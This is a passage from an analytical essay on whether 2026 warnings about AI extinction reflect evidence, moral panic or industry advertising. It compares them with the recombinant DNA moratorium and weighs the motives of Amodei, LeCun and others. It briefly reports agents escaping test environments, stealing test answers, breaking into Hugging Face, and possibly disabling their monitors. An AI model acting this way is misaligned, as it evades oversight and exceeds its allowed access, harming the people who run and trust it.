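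Garland notices the same thing in sociology, where few scholars apply the term to a fear they share. His best example is Philip Jenkins, who had written several books on moral panics and set out to write another about child pornography on the internet. Jenkins expected to find a minor problem that others had exaggerated, but he concluded that the problem was real and neglected.

Researchers can investigate parts of the AI question in a similar way. They can count how often agents break out of test environments, check whether newer models do so more often, and compare the results with what each side predicted. The incidents of 2026 show that some fear of badly behaved agents is reasonable. They are much weaker evidence about extinction, since an agent that steals the answers to a test is far less dangerous than one that could kill everybody.

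The alarm could be partly a panic. Garland points out that the fantasy of satanic abuse existed alongside ordinary child abuse, which was real. Fear of AI could likewise be proportionate about hacking and excessive about extinction. That is roughly Ng's view, though he would need to show that the extinction scenarios are fantasies.

### What threat inflation predicts

A threat can be inflated without any panic, and theories of threat inflation focus on the leaders who promote a danger. In a 2004 article on the campaign for the Iraq war, the political scientist Chaim Kaufmann asked why open debate had failed to correct the Bush administration's claims. He argued that it failed because the administration controlled the secret intelligence, people defer to a president on foreign policy, and neither the press nor the opposition challenged the administration effectively. If he is right, exaggeration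 should be harder to sustain when experts rebut one another in public.

Experts rebutted one another in the autumn of 2026, and the White House sided with the sceptics. Large majorities were still worried at the end of September, which is slight evidence against the idea that the fear depended on critics being silenced. But people may have heard much more from Coxon than from his opponents.

The theory also suggests that when leaders disagree, people will follow the ones they trust. The flat line among conservatives and the steep rise among liberals fit that prediction. But the prediction would probably hold for a real danger as well. Americans have divided along party lines over climate change, for which the evidence is very strong.

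Public argument is most useful when readers can check it. The psychologist Steven Pinker, who does not build AI, argued that intelligence isn't a single quantity that one can extrapolate from animals through people to a superintelligence, and that any intelligent system can know only what it learns by observation and experiment. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that nobody has a good reason to expect progress to stop just below human ability. He adds that Pinker doubted in 2022 that larger models would overcome simple arithmetic failures, which they soon did. Alexander makes the stronger case here because anyone can compare the models. But he needs further arguments to show that a machine more intelligent than people would be dangerous, and those are harder to check.

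Some of the relevant facts remain secret. AI companies know how their unreleased models behave, much as the Bush administration knew what its spies had reported, while LeCun and Ng have to argue without that information. A company could use its private knowledge to exaggerate a danger or to hide one. Doing either would be harder if companies let outside evaluators see what their employees see, as Amodei, Altman and Musk have promised.

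### Biologists and recombinant DNA

The case most often compared with AI began in the early 1970s, when biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and Berg postponed the experiment.

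In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. They asked scientists around the world to put off certain experiments until someone had evaluated the hazards, and admitted that nobody had yet demonstrated any. Several signers worked with the new techniques, so they were asking for limits on their own research. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, also signed.

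About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They decided that most of the work could resume under precautions that matched the estimated risk. The riskier experiments would need sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them, and scientists would still hold off on the most dangerous experiments. Watson had changed his mind and wanted to end the moratorium without such rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued strict guidelines in 1976.

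Researchers then tested the fear by exposing mice to bacteria carrying the DNA of a virus that causes tumours in rodents. They reported in 1979 that the bacteria posed almost no danger of infection. Years of laboratory work had also passed without a known accident of the kind people feared. The NIH relaxed its guidelines in stages, and by the early 1980s most experiments were exempt.

Watson was right that the danger was small. A hostile observer could also have pointed to several signs of a panic, including sudden concern, a frightened public and a fear that faded within a decade. But the fear faded because of evidence, and the scientists who raised it had asked for a limited delay to gather that evidence. The case shows that people who make a technology can be the first to fear it, without prompting from outsiders, and that a sincere, well-informed alarm can be mistaken.

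In 1975, nobody could tell from Watson's dissent alone who was right, because some distinguished biologists would probably have objected to the rules even if the bacteria had been dangerous.

AI differs from the bacteria research in important ways. Biologists could test their main fear on mice, but nobody can test human extinction on a small scale. They could also weaken their bacteria, whereas AI companies are trying to make their systems more capable. Unlike bacteria, an AI system might look for ways to escape. The NIH paid for much of the American research and could enforce its guidelines by withdrawing money, a power governments don't have over companies that raise billions from investors. The 1974 letter was also much narrower than the 2023 pause letter. It covered only certain experiments, while the pause would have stopped all training of systems above a certain level.

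A closer equivalent of the 1974 request would be a call to delay only the most worrying kind of AI research, such as letting AI systems design their successors without close supervision, until researchers had run agreed safety tests. If the tests went well, the sceptics could cite the results as evidence.

### What a split among builders is worth as evidence

You can use Bayes' theorem to calculate how much disagreement among builders should change your mind. Suppose the alarm either follows the evidence, is a panic, or is advertising, and you give each explanation a probability of one third before learning whether builders agree.

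Suppose, with invented numbers, that builders would be split with probability 0.8 if the alarm follows the evidence, because the evidence is incomplete and sensible people read it differently. The probability is 0.7 if the alarm is a panic, since some builders would stay calm, and 0.5 if it is advertising, since most builders would benefit from the same message. Because the three explanations start out equally likely, you can find the probability of each, once you learn that builders are split, by dividing its number by the total of 2.0. This gives 0.40 for evidence, 0.35 for panic and 0.25 for advertising.

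These inputs slightly favour the evidence, but other reasonable people would choose different ones. One person might think that good evidence would have persuaded more builders by now, and that a panic almost always leaves some prominent critics. Another might expect advertising to produce the most disagreement, because rival companies have reason to contradict one another's claims. A third might accept the original numbers but start out thinking a panic much more likely. The table shows what each should conclude, again using invented numbers.

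| Starting probabilities (evidence, panic, advertising) | Probability of a split under each | Evidence | Panic | Advertising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| equal | 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| equal | 0.6, 0.9, 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| equal | 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.23 |

The third row exactly reverses the order of the first. The calculation is also too simple, because the explanations can overlap. Some people may panic about a danger for which there is good evidence, and a company may use a warning it believes as advertising.

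A split among builders is weak evidence because all three explanations make it fairly likely. An observation that only one of them makes likely would be much stronger evidence. Suppose the alarmed builders predict how often the next generation of agents will try to disable their monitors, the sceptics predict that it will almost never happen, and independent tests prove the alarmed builders right. That would show that their alarm was a response to something real, though not that AI will cause extinction. If such a success had a probability of 0.6 when the alarm follows the evidence and 0.1 otherwise, the person in the first row should raise the probability of that explanation from 0.40 to 0.80. The person in the third row, who had thought advertising was the most likely explanation, should raise it from 0.25 to about 0.67.

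## Is the alarm a form of advertising?

A company that warns its product could destroy humanity is also telling people that the product is extraordinarily powerful. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argued that warnings of extinction can therefore double as advertising. The article appeared a month after Coxon left Anthropic, when several writers were reviving the charge of criti-hype, Lee Vinsel's word for criticism that spreads exaggerated claims about a technology by presenting them as dangers.

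### The case for the advertising theory

Vinsel's idea works best when a company's boast and its critics' fear are the same claim. Belshaw describes a good example from the writer Cory Doctorow. Mark Zuckerberg tells investors that Meta is developing technology with an amazing power to make people buy things, which Doctorow calls a "mind-control ray". Critics who warn that Meta can control minds are repeating the boast, and if the technology is mediocre, they have helped Meta raise money.

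Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) extends this argument to warnings of extinction. It argues that insiders who say their products could wipe out humanity mean that their work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment.

Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, an article for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, starts with a meeting at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953, where the heads of several American cigarette companies decided to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril thinks AI executives found a different way to avoid regulation, by talking about future dangers instead of present ones. In early 2023 politicians were discussing discrimination and deepfakes, and the European Union was negotiating its AI Act. By September Ursula von der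 Leyen, the president of the European Commission, was repeating the language of the May statement on extinction and praising voluntary rules that American AI companies had designed. Kayser-Bril doubts that the executives agreed on this in a secret meeting, and thinks it more likely that they saw the story worked and kept telling it.

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026), the science writer Ball argues that Silicon Valley has cultivated a myth of super-smart men whose inventions most people cannot comprehend. His argument doesn't assume that anyone is lying, since he writes that Silicon Valley's leaders "now seem to believe this myth themselves". In his account, they imply that AI is so dangerous because creating it took their special genius. Ball would rather challenge this framing than argue about probabilities.

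### What each motive predicts

Alexander thinks it is false that AI companies raise the alarm out of self-interest, and distinguishes three motives that supporters of this theory tend to treat as one. Companies may want to make their product look powerful, to draw attention away from the harm it already does, or to win rules that hurt their rivals. If these motives explain the alarm, each should leave different evidence.

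| Alleged motive | Who should warn | When | What they should ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making the product look powerful | people who sell AI or need investors | before share sales and launches | nothing that would reduce sales |
| Drawing attention from present harms | companies facing laws or lawsuits over those harms | while lawmakers are discussing them | research and voluntary promises |
| Winning rules that hurt rivals | large companies with closed models | when cheaper or open rivals are catching up | licences, costly tests, limits on open models |

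The first motive would lead us to expect more warnings than there have been. Microsoft and Meta have had plenty of AI to sell, but Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told WIRED in June 2023 that he was not at all worried about AGI. When an interviewer asked Zuckerberg in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, he answered "more hysterical".

None of the motives explains warnings from people who have nothing to sell. Most respondents to the AI Impacts surveys were academics, and in the University College London survey, university researchers were about as likely as industry researchers to name existential risk as their main worry.

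Ball himself mentions earlier warnings by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist Stephen Hawking, which would weaken any reply from him that academics have absorbed the industry's story. In mid-2016, when OpenAI was less than a year old and Anthropic did not exist, AI Impacts found a median estimate of 5% for an extremely bad outcome. Google already owned DeepMind, so the industry was part of the discussion, but no company had a chatbot to promote by calling it dangerous.

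Some people have also risked or given up money to warn about AI. Alexander points to Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, though this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Coxon probably gave up millions as well. Kokotajlo later started a nonprofit that warns about AI, and activists can gain fame and donations from fear, but these are uncertain rewards for risking $2 million.

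Ball finds it odd that the resignation of Coxon, a junior researcher, set off such a debate. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, calls the extinction scenarios absurd but defends Coxon against people who called him an entry-level employee or, without real evidence, a Democratic operative. Marcus treats him as a credible witness to what people inside OpenAI and Anthropic think, and a less reliable one on subjects outside his expertise, which seems right. But Coxon's sincerity is little evidence about the executives he left behind, who could still be cynical.

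### Amodei before Anthropic

Amodei, the executive critics accuse most often, was discussing dangerous AI about seven years before he co-founded Anthropic. On 27 October 2013, while he was a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, he joined a long discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to make advanced AI safe.

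Amodei was much less worried at the time of this discussion, which Alexander cites as evidence that the companies' leaders were giving "the exact same warnings" before they had companies. Yudkowsky described an AI that makes people happy by making them smile, until it becomes powerful enough to fill the universe with smiling faces instead. According to the summary MIRI (2014) published, Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, a computer science student, found this class of failures implausible. They also thought it should not be too hard to examine the internal state of an AI that only answers questions.

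In MIRI's transcript, Amodei suggested that many potentially world-ending AIs would misunderstand the world so badly that they would fail before they could threaten anyone. But he accepted that a machine devoted to making paperclips at any cost was possible in principle. He also thought an AI would be dangerous if its plans took account of how people would react to what it told them.

This shows that Amodei did not invent the danger to promote Anthropic, but his position may still have contributed to his later alarm. His fears grew over the same years that the technology advanced and his stake in it grew, so the record alone isn't enough to separate the two causes.

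His time at OpenAI is more helpful. In 2017, while working there, he said on a podcast that he hoped competing organisations could be made to cooperate on safety. He also hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who proposed a coalition of AI laboratories to prevent a catastrophic arms race. According to a New Yorker article that Alexander quotes, Hedley recalled that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking, "So how do we raise more money?" Brockman evidently didn't think the warning would raise money.

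### Warnings before a share sale

Some of the evidence fits the advertising theory. On 19 November 2026, about ten weeks after Amodei called for a slowdown, Anthropic went public in the largest initial share offering on record, worth about $81 billion according to the Associated Press. News that its technology is advancing at a frightening speed is obviously useful to a company about to sell shares.

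But Amodei's essay also came less than two months after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, which is a good reason for a sincere person to speak up. Anthropic has raised money every year it has existed, so almost any warning it gave would have been close in time to an appeal to investors.

Jacobin observes that talk of extinction hasn't hurt business, but that doesn't mean the talk has helped. Investors may have bought Anthropic's shares because its revenue was growing, and they might have paid more for a company whose chief executive sounded relaxed.

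The content of Amodei's request is more revealing than its timing. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* examines his earlier proposal that laws require transparency first, to give governments the evidence to write stricter rules later. He feared that overly prescriptive laws would become "safety theater". But he also thought powerful AI was only one or two years away, and California had passed its transparency law, SB 53, almost three years after ChatGPT's release. Transformer reasonably asks how governments could write the stricter rules in time.

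You would expect a terrifying warning with a modest request from someone who wanted to make the product look powerful and keep selling it. You would also expect it from someone who had watched Newsom veto SB 1047 and wanted a bill that could pass. By November 2026 Amodei was asking for mandatory testing and limits on how fast AI improves itself. If governments agreed, these measures would be expensive for his own company, which makes advertising a less likely motive.

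### Rules that hurt rivals

Amodei responds to the charge of regulatory capture by saying that Anthropic tries to slow down the leading companies while helping smaller ones. According to Fortune (2026), he points out that many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or spending on training, or apply only to the most advanced models. Anyone can check this by reading the bills. But such exemptions don't fully address Ng's worry about start-ups that depend on large companies' free models.

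The dispute over open models in July 2026 gives the critics better evidence. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, performed nearly as well as the best American systems. It was open-weight, meaning anyone could download the numbers that determine how it behaves. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that dozens of companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter against government restrictions on such models. Anthropic didn't sign, and Amodei then wrote that he had "never advocated" a ban.

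But Anthropic's reply also called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, according to Willison. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, often to copy a capable model's skills cheaply. Stopping it might keep dangerous abilities away from careless developers, and it would certainly protect Anthropic from copycat competitors. Because the policy could serve both purposes, support for it doesn't show which one its supporters care about more.

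OpenAI and Google also sell closed models and would have gained from restrictions on Kimi K3, but they signed the letter defending it. This suggests that the leading companies were not using fear of AI to get rid of open rivals. The letter's supporters also had commercial interests. Michele Catasta, president of Replit, a programming company that signed the letter, told Fortune (2026) that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure", which companies that spend heavily on AI would welcome.

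### Did extinction crowd out other harms?

Kayser-Bril cites the March 2023 pause letter as evidence of distraction, noting that no executive who signed it then paused. That is a fair criticism of Elon Musk, who founded an AI company the same year. But the letter also included questions about propaganda and job losses, which would be odd if the aim was to distract politicians from those issues.

The European Union also adopted rules on present harms in its 2024 AI Act, and the law mentions loss of control as well. Kayser-Bril says von der Leyen later pushed to weaken much of it, but companies have many ways to lobby against a law without invoking catastrophic risk.

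The academic version of the argument has weakened. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) called existential risk an ideological distraction from the concentration of computing and economic power in a few companies, partly because AI showed no sign of sustained self-improvement and people still made every major advance in AI design. Within a year, AI was doing a growing share of the research at leading companies. The concentration of power is still a serious problem, but concern about self-improving AI is now harder to dismiss as a distraction from it.

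A milder criticism of letters from industry leaders applies whatever the signatories' motives. In a Nature editorial reproduced by the AI Now Institute, the institute's director, Amba Kak, says such letters draw "boundaries around who counts as an expert". People who have lost a job or a loan because of a faulty algorithm may know a lot about AI's harms and never appear on a list of notable signatories.

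Researchers could test whether talk of extinction has displaced other subjects by counting the hours that legislatures spent on discrimination, deepfakes and jobs before and after the spring of 2023. They could then see whether the total fell most where talk of extinction rose most. If attention to every kind of AI risk rose together, that would be evidence against the distraction theory.

### A sincere warning can still sell

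Kayser-Bril notes that even the nuclear industry has always played down the risk of catastrophe, and calls the AI companies' strategy radically new. If the strategy worked, you might expect other industries to have discovered it long ago. The best reply is that AI is unusual because the intelligence that might let it outwit humanity could also let it do a company's accounts, whereas electricity customers gain nothing from a reactor's ability to explode.

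If this is right, a warning can raise sales even when the person giving it is honest and nobody notices the effect. Imagine that 100 people found AI companies, and 20 of them sincerely fear AI and say so. Suppose 5% of such companies normally survive, but sounding worried doubles the chance because it attracts talented staff and investors. Two of the 20 worried founders' companies would survive, along with four of the other 80. Worried founders would then make up a third of the surviving founders, up from a fifth at the start, though none of them had lied or planned to profit from fear.

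This may have happened to some extent at Anthropic, since Amodei has written that the company's reputation for responsible practices attracted many recruits. His 2013 remarks therefore don't rebut Ball's view that the industry believes its own story, only the accusation that he is making it up.

Warnings would reduce sales if fear drove away more customers than it attracted. Private sales records might show which effect is larger, which essays about motives can't do. Someone could compare how sales change after a prominent warning at companies that warn and at companies that don't.

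### The dissenters have products too

In May 2026, after Amodei forecast large losses of office jobs, LeCun's advice on such claims was "Don't listen to CEOs," because they have "a vested interest in propping up the power of the products they sell" (Capacity's *‘Don’t listen to CEOs’* (2026)).

By the same rule, people should be careful when listening to LeCun. His company, AMI Labs, is betting that world models will replace language models, so it benefits when investors lose faith in OpenAI and Anthropic. Constantin reports that LeCun predicted a "big bubble explosion" unless the AI labs raise their prices (*Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*, 2026). He may be right about the bubble, but his company would be an obvious place for disappointed investors to put their money.

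LeCun dismissed the danger of extinction years before AMI Labs existed, just as Amodei discussed it years before Anthropic existed. LeCun deserves similar credit for consistency, though perhaps a little less, because he was working at the time for Meta, which gave away its models and would have suffered from rules against doing so.

Ng's start-ups and Huang's chip business also stand to gain from fast, lightly regulated development. Reassurance can help a business by keeping regulators away and customers calm, so a financial interest is no more reason to dismiss the alarm than to dismiss the dissent.

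### LeCun's theories about Amodei

LeCun has offered several explanations of Amodei's behaviour. While still at Meta, he said that someone who fears AGI but keeps working on it must either be "intellectually dishonest and/or morally corrupt" or have a "huge superiority complex" and think that ordinary people can't be trusted with AI (The Decoder).

In late 2025, Anthropic warned about a large cyberattack carried out with AI, and a US senator called for tougher regulation. This time, according to The Decoder, LeCun accused companies like Anthropic of deliberately using dubious studies to frighten people into accepting rules that would shut out open models. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, made a similar accusation.

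By October 2026 he was calling Amodei "completely deluded". Forlini also quotes him as saying that talk of AI killing everyone, from Amodei and Altman, was "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". The first remark implies that Amodei believes what he says and isn't inventing a danger to hurt his rivals, and the second implies that the warnings are a poor way to make AI look attractive.

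LeCun could reconcile most of this by saying that Amodei sincerely fears AI, and that his fear frightens the public and leads him to support rules that happen to hurt open models. A campaign can persuade senators without winning customers. But on that account, the harm to open models is a side effect of a mistaken belief, and the remedy is to show that the belief is mistaken.

LeCun also blames effective altruism, whose followers he accuses of "paranoia". Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, reports LeCun's claim that Amodei keeps his distance from Open Philanthropy, a funder with roots in that movement, but is "totally into it". Amodei denies being an effective altruist, but MIRI's summary of the 2013 discussion described him as a member of the effective altruism community, which gives LeCun some support. Still, someone who joined such a movement in his twenties or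 thirties, before he had anything to sell, is more likely to be sincere than scheming.

### Why dissent gives the critics little help

LeCun has made large claims for AI himself, so he is an odd source for critics of AI hype, who may be tempted to quote him and Ng as proof that the alarm is nonsense. *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026), for example, approvingly publishes a speech in which LeCun called fears of AI overblown and compared AI to the printing press. Belshaw had earlier written about Vinsel's essay on criti-hype.

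LeCun also expects machines to outsmart people eventually. Vinsel complained that critics accept this sort of prediction and merely add horrors to it, whereas LeCun accepts it and adds benefits. If LeCun's expertise makes him credible when he doubts extinction, it also makes him credible when he predicts extraordinarily powerful AI, a prediction that a critic of hype would presumably prefer to reject.

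Vinsel and like-minded critics doubt the promises as well as the threats. The National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises a 2024 piece in which he complains that academics who publicly condemn the harms of technology then study the latest fashionable inventions, which hardly anyone uses yet. He would rather they studied whatever is hurting people now. Marcus is closer to this position than LeCun is, because he rejects the extinction scenarios but insists that AI is already causing harm.

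Dissent does refute the claim that the AI industry has a single message and purpose. When Ball calls extinction a story the industry has imposed on everyone else, he leaves out the many people in the industry who have spent years trying to stop that story from spreading. Amodei, Huang and LeCun would each profit from a different public mood. In the autumn of 2026, Amodei wanted AI companies to slow down, Huang wanted them to move fast, and LeCun wanted investors to back a different technology.

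A particular company may still have used a particular warning to sell its product or hurt a competitor. Proving this narrower accusation would probably take internal documents like those that lawsuits eventually forced tobacco companies to release.
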